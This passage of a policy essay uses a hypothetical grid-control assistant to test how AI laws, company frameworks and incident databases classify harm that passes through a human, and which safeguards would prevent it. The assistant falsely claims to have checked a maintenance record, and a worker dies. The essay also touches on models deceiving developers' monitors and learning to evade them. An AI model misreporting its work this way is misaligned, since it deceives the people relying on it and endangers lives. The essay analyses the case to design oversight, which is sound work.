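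**Harmful manipulation** is the risk of enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, such as through persuasion or deception. A control room operator in winter is arguably a high-stakes decision-maker. But "strategic" and "targeting" both suggest a plan, whereas the assistant would have told anyone who asked that it had checked.

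**Loss of control** is the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code mentions misalignment and deception as possible sources, and the assistant may have been misaligned. But this case doesn't fit the definition, because the grid company could have switched the assistant off at any moment, and would have done so if anyone had known it was misreporting its work. Saying that the company couldn't direct the assistant because of the misreporting would stretch the term too far, since a broken fuel gauge would then count as loss of control of a car.

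Neither risk naturally covers an unplanned falsehood that leads an operator to cause a blackout. The Code does ask signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four, and it lists a tendency to hallucinate among the model traits to consider when they do. A careful developer could therefore identify the risk of such a blackout in advance, but the Code doesn't require it to reach that conclusion. Once people have died, the Code's provisions on serious incidents follow the Act's broad definition, with the same reporting limits of 2 and 10 days. The developer might therefore have to report the blackout within two days, even though it wasn't required to plan for one.

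### Three states, one definition

The leading American rules for frontier models come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to report "critical safety incidents". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI legislation, defines catastrophic risk in two parts. The model must materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. And in that incident the model must do one of three things:

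- provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- engage in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under the statute, sixty deaths are enough only if they are linked to one of the three kinds of conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* makes this link easy to miss because it lists the death toll and the kinds of conduct as parallel items, as if the deaths would be enough by themselves.

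At first sight, the second kind of conduct excludes any harm that a person carried out. The operator literally intervened by disconnecting the line, so a developer would say that this harm is excluded.

Much depends on whether the "conduct" was the switching, which a human did, or the false statement, which no human oversaw as the assistant produced it and which the operator could not check afterwards. The statute also refers to "meaningful" oversight, and an operator who can see only the sentence she is supposed to supervise seems to add little as a supervisor. A court could reasonably find that a deceived person provides no meaningful oversight of the deception. The statute's wording therefore doesn't exclude human-mediated harm as clearly as it first appears to.

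The list of crimes is harder to satisfy. A human colleague who falsely claimed, out of laziness or habit, to have checked the backup line would not normally be guilty of murder, which requires malice. In California, malice includes conscious disregard for life. The colleague would more likely be charged with involuntary manslaughter, which the definition doesn't include. Theft by false pretense is the one listed crime that consists of lying, and it requires the liar to obtain property. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds fraud in its summary of the definition, but the statute doesn't name fraud, which would require intent anyway.

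Now suppose the assistant had lied in order to kill those sixty people. A human who did that would be guilty of murder through an innocent agent, like the mother with the laudanum, and the operator's part in the deaths would not be a defense. California's SB 53 may well cover this version of the blackout, although it has no test for deciding whether a model has the state of mind that murder requires. The same sixty deaths are therefore arguably inside the statute's definition if the assistant meant to cause them, but probably outside it if the falsehood was unplanned.

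The third kind of conduct doesn't cover the unplanned case either. A user who asks for a check and is falsely told it was done has lost some control over the system, but "evading" suggests a system that escapes someone's control.

Under a separate clause of SB 53 on deception, a critical safety incident includes a model using deceptive techniques "against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The clause doesn't require a death, but it names only the developer as the target and doesn't mention users. An assistant that hid its activity from the developer's monitors could therefore be reportable before it did any damage, while one that told operators in forty control rooms about checks that never took place would not be reportable under this clause.

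That leaves "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", which has no minimum number of victims. The statute doesn't define loss of control. If the term has the same meaning as in the European Code, the blackout doesn't qualify here either.

One argument for a wider reading is that the legislature's findings refer to catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and the blackout is a malfunction in any ordinary sense. A court can use findings to interpret an ambiguous phrase, but it can't use them to add manslaughter to a list that omits it.

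New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature first passed it, used different wording. It dealt with "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Sixty deaths would not have met that threshold, though the damage might have. In other respects, that version suited human-mediated harm better. It covered crimes of recklessness and gross negligence as well as crimes of intent. It also treated harm by an "intervening human actor" as the developer's if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and a better design or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented the harm. The operator fits this rule almost perfectly, but the bill also required conduct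 with no meaningful human intervention, so the result would have been uncertain.

The final version dropped all this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that it uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also allows a developer to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. A developer could readily make that argument when a human operator carried out the harmful act.

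Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J. B. Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat the deciding words, including the clause about deceiving the developer. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. They give developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California, but the shorter deadline doesn't affect events that nobody has to report.

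Illinois goes furthest by requiring an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the statute's requirements for its framework, which addresses catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, so a developer could pass even if its model regularly reports checks it hasn't made.

### What companies have promised to watch for

Developers may set wider thresholds than the law requires. Google DeepMind added one for harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches this threshold if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm as a result. The framework lists the threshold under misuse, so it concerns people who use a persuasive model on others. A separate part of the framework,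 on misalignment, covers models that might undermine human control.

This fits poorly with Shah and colleagues' paper from the same company, which uses a system that faked polls to win over city planners as an example of misalignment. The bigger problem is that the threshold measures persuasive ability, which the grid assistant didn't need. The operator believed its plain statement because her employer had told her that the assistant reads the records, and a much weaker model could have misled her equally well.

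OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in the second version, in April 2025, after listing it as one of four risk categories in the first. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those limits govern what users do, and the operator did nothing wrong as a user. The Model Spec is more relevant because it requires models not to mislead people. A model that falsely claimed to have checked something would break that rule without approaching the second version's threshold for severe risk, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

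Anthropic's approach comes closest to covering the control-room case. Its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk considers a model that uses its access within an organisation to manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decision-making, which could include misleading an employee. The report argued that the risk was very low, partly because Claude Opus 4 seemed to lack consistent, coherent dangerous goals. This reasoning is sensible for sabotage but gives almost no reassurance about blackouts, since the grid assistant didn't have such goals either. In February 2026, Anthropic made risk reports a regular part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it could use them to discuss harm that involves no deliberate sabotage.

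### What gets counted

Regulators and researchers also learn from collections of past incidents, whose usefulness depends on how they define an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. A serious incident involves a death or comparable damage. An event that could have caused harm but didn't is an AI hazard.

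The blackout is plainly a serious incident by this definition. It might even be a disaster, a further category that *AI Act incident notification* describes, which includes disruption that may exceed a community's capacity to cope using its own resources. The word "use" makes the OECD's definition broader than the Commission's draft. If an operator deliberately used the assistant to time a murder, that would also count as an OECD incident, and a bare count of incidents would not distinguish her case from that of the operator who was deceived.

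The public AI Incident Database accepts reports of an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Under one of its coding schemes, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a harm is clearly linked to the technology if, roughly, it might not have happened had the technology behaved differently, even if a person acted between the system's output and the harm.

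The same events can produce very different counts under different definitions. Suppose the original grid assistant falsely claims 300 times in a year to have checked a line. In 299 cases the line happens to be clear, and in the other a worker dies. Under the OECD's definitions, there would be one serious incident and up to 299 hazards, or perhaps one long "series of events". Under the AI Act, there would be one serious incident, because the Act imposes no duty to report anything less. The AI Incident Database would probably have one entry, since nobody outside the control room would hear of the near misses. Under the three American statutes, the count would be zero. A reader could therefore conclude that false assurances are common, rare or unknown, depending on the source.

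The suits over chatbots raise the same difficulty with real events. In *Gavalas v. Google*, the father describes a drive to the airport that hurt nobody and a death three days later. A coder could record these as a hazard and a serious incident, or as a single incident that lasted for weeks. The AI Incident Database can include allegations without treating them as proven. A coder who requires proof that the system led to the death has to wait for a court to rule, which may never happen if the case settles.

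The Birmingham case is even harder. Copilot invented a football match, but the police commanders had other reasons for recommending the ban. A coder who treats the ban as the harm and asks whether it would have happened anyway should probably leave the case out, but if the harm is false evidence being put before a public body, the case should be included.

Labels also affect which incidents researchers find. Machine-made codes in the AI Incident Database follow Slattery and colleagues' scheme. A researcher who counts only the entries coded as caused by AI would find the blackout only if the coder had focused on the false answer rather than the switch. Trends in "AI-caused harm" can therefore change because coders start classifying cases like the operator's differently.

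### Outcome or intent

A reporting rule based on outcomes has a large practical advantage because providers can often establish outcomes soon after an incident. Two days after a blackout, a provider can know that sixty people are dead and that the log shows no opened record, but not what the assistant intended. On the evidence available in the grid example, it may never know the intent. If the duty to report depended on intent, providers would report the clearest cases late and would not report the unclear ones.

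Making the duty to report depend on the model's intent also gives developers a reason not to look for deception. The developer holds the training records and has the best access to the model's activations. If it has to report only when it finds deception, it can avoid reporting by not looking. Under the Commission's draft, the incident itself triggers the duty to investigate, so the provider can't avoid it by declining to form a view about the model's motives.

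The objection is that nearly everything leads to bad outcomes somewhere. Doctors, engineers and police officers now routinely consult AI systems, and some of their mistakes will trace back to a wrong answer. The Commission's draft acknowledges the risk of a flow of reports that need no action, and relies on the word "serious" to filter them out. But that word covers only the size of the harm, not how ordinary the error was. Suppose a safety tool searches a gas network's sensor data for leaks, and its documentation accurately states that it misses one leak in twenty. The tool performs as promised, but the draft includes "misclassifications" in its list of incidents and malfunctions. If a missed leak led to a death or serious damage, the provider might have to file a report, even if the tool found far more leaks than the inspectors it replaced.

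This seems to be a real drawback, but a better remedy than looking at intent is to compare the error with what the provider promised. European medical device law already does something similar by requiring manufacturers to file trend reports when known problems become significantly more frequent or severe. The leak detector would then need a report only if it began to miss more than one leak in twenty. The grid assistant would need one at once unless its documentation said that it sometimes invents checks, which a vendor is unlikely to write because few grid companies would buy such a product.

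How much over-inclusion is tolerable also depends on its consequences. An unnecessary incident report takes some staff time and involves no admission of fault, while an unjustified finding under Article 5 can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. It is therefore reasonable for the AI Act to define incidents by their results but to require some technique as well before it bans a practice. The American statutes are harder to defend because they apply a test built around crimes to a duty to tell the state what happened. Their drafters wanted to avoid burdening developers and to concentrate on the dangers peculiar to the most capable models. That is a fair aim for the published frameworks, but a weak reason not to require a report of sixty deaths.

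Outcome rules also have a gap, because they apply only after somebody is hurt. The 299 false claims that did no damage were the best warning available, and of the binding rules discussed here, only the American deception clause is aimed at such warnings. It would have applied if the assistant had been deceiving its developer.

| Regime | Deciding words | Result for the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques"; "the objective, or the effect" | Unclear; a stronger case if training produced a habit of false assurance |
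| AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 73 | "directly or indirectly leads to" | Covered if the assistant is high-risk, from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | "serious incidents", for models with systemic risk | Probably covered already |
| Code of Practice, harmful manipulation | "strategic distortion" | Probably excluded |
| Code of Practice, loss of control | Humans can't reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Probably excluded |
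| California, New York (as amended) and Illinois, catastrophic risk | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", plus a listed crime | Excluded if the falsehood was unplanned; arguably covered if the assistant meant to kill |
| The same three laws, deception clause | "against the frontier developer" | Excluded |
| Google DeepMind, version of September 2025 | Systematic and substantial change of beliefs, under misuse | Excluded |
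| OpenAI, version of April 2025 | No persuasion category; severe harm means thousands of victims | Excluded |
| Anthropic, pilot sabotage report | Manipulating or tampering with an organisation's decisions | Excluded unless the assistant acted as a saboteur |
| OECD definitions | "development, use or malfunction" | Covered as a serious incident |
| AI Incident Database | "alleged harm or near harm event" | Covered |

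## How the label steers the choice of safeguards

After a death, the grid company has to change something, whether or not any regulator wanted a report. The label it gives the case will influence what it changes, because engineers already have a set of remedies for each kind of harm. Shah and colleagues suggest the following for their four areas:

| Label | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Training the model to refuse harmful requests, limiting access to vetted users, monitoring what users do, protecting the model's weights from theft, hardening society's defences |
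| Misalignment | Better oversight of the model's outputs, training that covers more of the situations where it could go wrong, access limits and monitoring that treat the model as a possible culprit |
| Mistakes | More capable models, no deployment where the stakes are extreme, "shields" that verify an action before it takes effect, deployment in stages |
| Structural risks | New norms and institutions, usually designed for one risk at a time |

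They developed only the first two lists in detail. The original grid death is a hard case for all of the lists, because the user meant well and the assistant had no lasting goal.

### Safeguards against a bad user

No safeguard designed to catch malicious users would have stopped the operator. She is a vetted employee with a routine question, so she has access, a model trained to refuse harmful requests answers her, and her activity looks ordinary to a monitor.

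Shah and colleagues also recommend testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If it can't help anyone cause severe harm, they see no need for further measures against misuse. The grid assistant could easily pass such a test, since writing a false sentence about a maintenance record takes no expertise in weapons or hacking.

Refusal training could even make the control room more dangerous. A developer might train the assistant not to reveal where line crews are, in case a murderer asks. An honest operator would then lose a warning that a crew is on the line.

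The last item on the misuse list is more useful. Shah and colleagues suggest hardening society's defences, for instance by quickly patching weaknesses in critical infrastructure, so that an attack fails even if the attacker has a capable model. A lock on the breaker likewise protects the worker whatever the operator intends.

### Safeguards against a bad model

The misalignment list does better, although parts of it assume an adversary. Shah and colleagues want "informed oversight", in which the people judging an output have all the information the system had when it produced it, and endorse only what they should. For the grid assistant, this could be as simple as showing raters the software log beside each reply. A rater who sees that the assistant opened no record has no reason to reward it for saying "I checked", whether or not the assistant has a goal.

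The second line of defence assumes that training has failed and treats the model as an untrusted insider. Limiting its access achieves little here, because the assistant only needs to read records and write replies. Monitoring achieves much more, because a short program could check the log whenever the assistant says it has checked something, and hold back the reply if it opened nothing. This would catch the false claim whether it came from a scheme, a habit or chance.

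Shah and colleagues warn against using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal, since the model may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Similarly, if training rewards an assistant for opening the record, it could learn to open the record and ignore its contents, even if it isn't trying to hide anything. The company would need somebody to compare a sample of replies with the contents of the records, not just with the list of opened files.

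### Safeguards against mistakes

More capable models would misread fewer records, but they may still claim to have checked things they haven't, since Ren and colleagues found that larger models were not more honest. Greater capability also can't supply facts that nobody entered. Shah and colleagues point out that medical staff often pass on important information by word of mouth, which a system that reads only digital records will miss. The same problem arises when a crew radios in after the last update.

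A rule that keeps AI out of extreme-stakes settings by reserving decisions for people still lets a false statement from an AI system determine what they decide. The paper's example of keeping AI out is the affirmation by the leaders of the United States and China that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A human also controlled the switch in the grid case. To save the worker, the company would have had to ban operators from asking the assistant about lines, as well as keep the assistant away from the switch.

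Shields have a similar gap. A shield checks an AI system's actions before they take effect in the physical world, and one shield kept an AI that cooled data centres within safe limits. But the grid assistant only writes sentences, so it issues no commands for a shield to check.

The company could instead fit the breaker with an interlock that checks the maintenance record and keeps the breaker open while a crew is listed, no matter who gives the command to close it. The interlock would fail if the record were out of date, but the crew's own padlock would still work.

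### Two harms in 10,000 consultations

To compare these safeguards, it helps to put numbers on the chain. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose people consult an assistant 10,000 times. It gives a false answer 1% of the time, and they believe 80% of those answers. They act on 50% of the false beliefs, and 5% of the acts do harm:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.80 \times 0.50 \times 0.05 = 2$$

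| Change | Harms |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| The assistant gives half as many false answers | 1 |
| People believe 60% of the false answers instead of 80% | 1.5 |
| The company excludes the malicious 1% of users | 1.98 |
| A lock reduces the harmful share of acts from 5% to 1% | 0.4 |

The figure for malicious users assumes that they consult the assistant at the average rate. Excluding them removes 100 consultations and therefore only 1% of the harm from false answers, the problem that killed the worker. It may also prevent deliberate attacks, which this chain does not include.

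Making people less likely to believe the assistant's answers can create a lot of extra work. If they become as sceptical of true answers as of false ones, they will doubt 1,980 more true answers along with 20 more false ones. Checking all 2,000 would take about 67 hours at two minutes each and prevent half a harm. That might be worthwhile in a control room but would not be on a recipe website. Showing people which files the assistant opened should lead to fewer extra checks, because it gives them a reason to doubt only the answers that the assistant gave without looking anything up.

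The same figures show how a staged deployment can mislead the company. In a trial of 1,000 consultations, the chance that nobody gets hurt is about 82%. The trial would still contain about ten false answers, which somebody could find by comparing the answers with the records. If the company only counted accidents, the trial would be falsely reassuring.

Multiplying the rates correctly describes the situation before any change, because each rate applies only to cases that have passed the previous link. Predicting the effect of a change also requires assuming that changing one link leaves the rates at the others as they were. That assumption can fail in several ways.

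Suppose people disbelieved 20 of the 100 false answers because they were absurd. A better model might eliminate those 20 first, which would reduce false answers by a fifth but still leave two harms. Or suppose the developer halves the false answers and people notice that the assistant has become more reliable. If they now believe 95% of the remaining false answers and act on 70% of those beliefs, there will be about 1.7 harms instead of 1.

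A shared cause can also weaken a safeguard. Say that half of the 100 false answers come on late shifts, when tired operators believe all 50 and act on 34. On other shifts they believe 30 and act on 6, so the totals are still 80 and 40. The company adds a warning that operators read only when they have time. On the other shifts, they now believe 10 false answers instead of 30 and act on 2 instead of 6. Overall belief falls to 60%, as in the table, but operators still act on 36 false answers, leading to 1.8 harms, because the warning helped only on shifts when they were already less likely to act on what they believed.

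### Rewarding "I don't know"

There is evidence for safeguards on the first link. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a student who doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who tune and select models for high scores therefore end up with models that guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

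The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in each question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If the model has probability *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *q* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

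This would not be enough for the grid assistant. In the earlier example of 300 false claims in a year, the line happened to be clear 299 times. An assistant that never opens a record could say "clear" with 99.7% confidence, well above a target of 0.9. The penalty would have to exceed 299 points before guessing scored worse on average than not answering. Error penalties discourage answers that are likely to be wrong, but here the answer is likely to be right, and the danger comes from the assistant's claim to have checked. Developers can grade that claim separately against the log.

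In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later article in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of stated penalties on four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), using the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. As an example of a safeguard, they had each model answer twice and judge whether its answers agreed. The model gave its first answer if the answers agreed and abstained otherwise.

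Under ordinary scoring, this safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer chasing the top score would reject it. The researchers then told the models how much credit they would get for abstaining, at levels equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for an error. The safeguard now raised the score of every model at every level. (With no penalty, the model used its second answer to pick the better of the two and did not abstain.)

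The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a model that never answered would have done better.

This experiment is more about developers' incentives than users' safety. It shows that a different scoring rule would favour a more cautious system, but not that the people who run leaderboards will adopt the rule. It also did not measure whether anyone believed the answers or acted on them.

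Training a model to follow a stated confidence target has proved harder than scoring it against one. In an earlier attempt, the model behaved much the same whatever target it was given. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how the training method scales rewards. The method samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose half the answers are right and half wrong. With a penalty of 1 point, the rewards are 1 and −1, and with a penalty of 9 points they are 1 and −9. Scaling turns both pairs into 1 and −1, so the model never learns that an error is worse under the larger penalty.

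He and colleagues left out the division, which turns the second pair into 5 and −5. Very large penalties could then destabilise training, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets during training. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 30,000 questions and tested them on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The target had little effect on models trained with earlier methods.

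An accuracy of 81% is still short of the 90% the user asked for. The shortfall was much larger on a verified version of SimpleQA, where the answers mostly depend on whether the model knows an obscure fact. Averaged over all the targets, the smaller model's accuracy there was about 38 percentage points below what the prompt required, almost the same shortfall as after ordinary training.

However, its score on those questions improved from −0.213 to −0.107. The score deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining, so the model must have declined to answer more often. This helps prevent harm because fewer people receive a false answer, but those who do get an answer have little more reason to trust it than before.

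The grid company can't retrain its assistant, but it can change the prompt. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this kind of change. The model stays the same, and the prompt includes the payoffs for answering and abstaining, along with a request for humility and truthfulness.

### Making people check before they act

Safeguards on the second link have to change what people do with an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three interfaces that interrupt quick agreement with an AI system. One made people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. The experiment had 199 participants and compared these interfaces with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion with an explanation. The three interfaces reduced overreliance, but people gave the worst ratings to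 the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

An interruption helps only if the person has information to reason from. Participants in such a study can reason about the problem in front of them, but the grid operator can't work out just by thinking whether a crew is on a line ten miles away. Making her wait thirty seconds before reading the reply would only delay her energising the line. She needs the record itself, or at least a sign that the assistant never opened it.

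A more recent preregistered experiment supports giving people that kind of evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Adding an explanation made them rely more on the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

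This suggests that in the control room, a longer and more convincing reply could do harm, while a link to the maintenance record could help. But the participants risked only a wrong answer, and neither trial followed people as far as an act that could hurt someone. The trials' results are relevant to the 80% in the invented calculation, but not to the 50% or the 5%.

### Does a better assistant also help a murderer?

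A safeguard that reduces the risk under one label can increase it under another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a future system that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. An AGI whose goals differ from those of its designers might take control from humanity, but if it reliably does what its controllers want, they might use it to dominate everyone else.

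They first call this a dilemma but conclude that it is a tradeoff whose size researchers have to find out. Alignment comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power without becoming a perfect tool for a dictator. It also matters whose goals the system serves, because if it served the interests of everyone who could be harmed, there would be no outsiders whose interests it could sacrifice.

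Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less hopeful about what happens in practice. Training on human feedback makes a model more helpful and predictable, and editing its internal representations gives even finer control over its behaviour. Anyone with the necessary access can use the same techniques for harmful purposes. They argue that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, because nobody could get the system to carry out a plan. They think a milder form of the tradeoff may exist for current systems.

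The tradeoff arises only when someone has a harmful aim, so it does not arise between the assistant and the operator who took reasonable care. A more honest assistant gives her nothing she could misuse. The tradeoff can still arise across all the people who use the assistant, because the operator who wanted the worker dead also needed a true answer, and an assistant that always opens the record would serve that operator better too.

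With the invented figures, halving the rate of false answers prevents about one harm in the 9,900 consultations by well-meaning users. It also raises the expected number of true answers in the 100 consultations by malicious users from 99 to 99.5, which would add only half an attack even if every true answer made a successful attack possible. The improvement is worth making unless an attack is at least about twice as bad as an accident. In a control room, most true answers are no use to an attacker, so the balance is probably much better than this. But one extra attack of the catastrophic kind that concerns Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung could outweigh a great many prevented accidents.

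A side remark in their paper is more relevant to well-meaning users. They mention that alignment techniques might work well but not reliably enough, and so give a false impression of safety that makes people careless. They set this possibility aside, and the carelessness they have in mind lets somebody else misuse the system. But carelessness can also cause harm when nobody intends it, as in the calculation where a more reliable assistant leads people to believe 95% of its remaining false answers. For human-mediated harm, the more pressing tradeoff is between the system's reliability and the user's vigilance.

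Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also look for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other. Their examples include outside risk assessments before deployment, clearer liability and less competitive pressure on developers. The lock on the breaker has the same advantage on a small scale. It stops the operator whether they were deceived, were careless or wanted to kill, and it doesn't become less effective as the assistant improves.

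### One label or several

The main argument for choosing a single label is that the necessary fixes are more likely to be made. If the investigators write "misalignment", the developer has a problem to fix and the grid company knows whom to press for the fix. With three labels, the developer may wait for the company to install a lock while the company waits for the developer to retrain the system. A single label also keeps a company from buying every safeguard on every list, including user monitoring that would prevent one harm in a hundred.

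For mixed cases, however, Shah and colleagues expect that relying mainly on the safeguards from each area involved will still be productive, though they add that some combinations may need their own. The grid death seems to be such a case. Two of the measures that fit it best, a screen that shows what the assistant opened and a check on an action taken by a person, do not appear by name on any of the lists.

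Combining safeguards also prevents more harm than the padlock alone. If the system gives half as many false answers, people believe 60% of them and the breaker is padlocked, the expected number of harms falls from 2 to 0.15. With only the padlock, it falls to 0.4. These figures again assume that the safeguards work independently. A program that holds back unsupported claims and a screen that lists the opened files both depend on the software log, so a fault in the log would disable both of them, but not the padlock.

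Combining safeguards is therefore the better policy for human-mediated harm, as long as someone is responsible for each one. This addresses most of the worry about shared responsibility, because the company can assign the log display to one manager and the lock to another without deciding whose label is correct. The label still matters to the developer, who needs to improve the data feed if the system relied on an outdated record, or change the training rewards if it learned to give false assurances. Finding out which happened could take months, but the company can put a lock on the breaker in the meantime.
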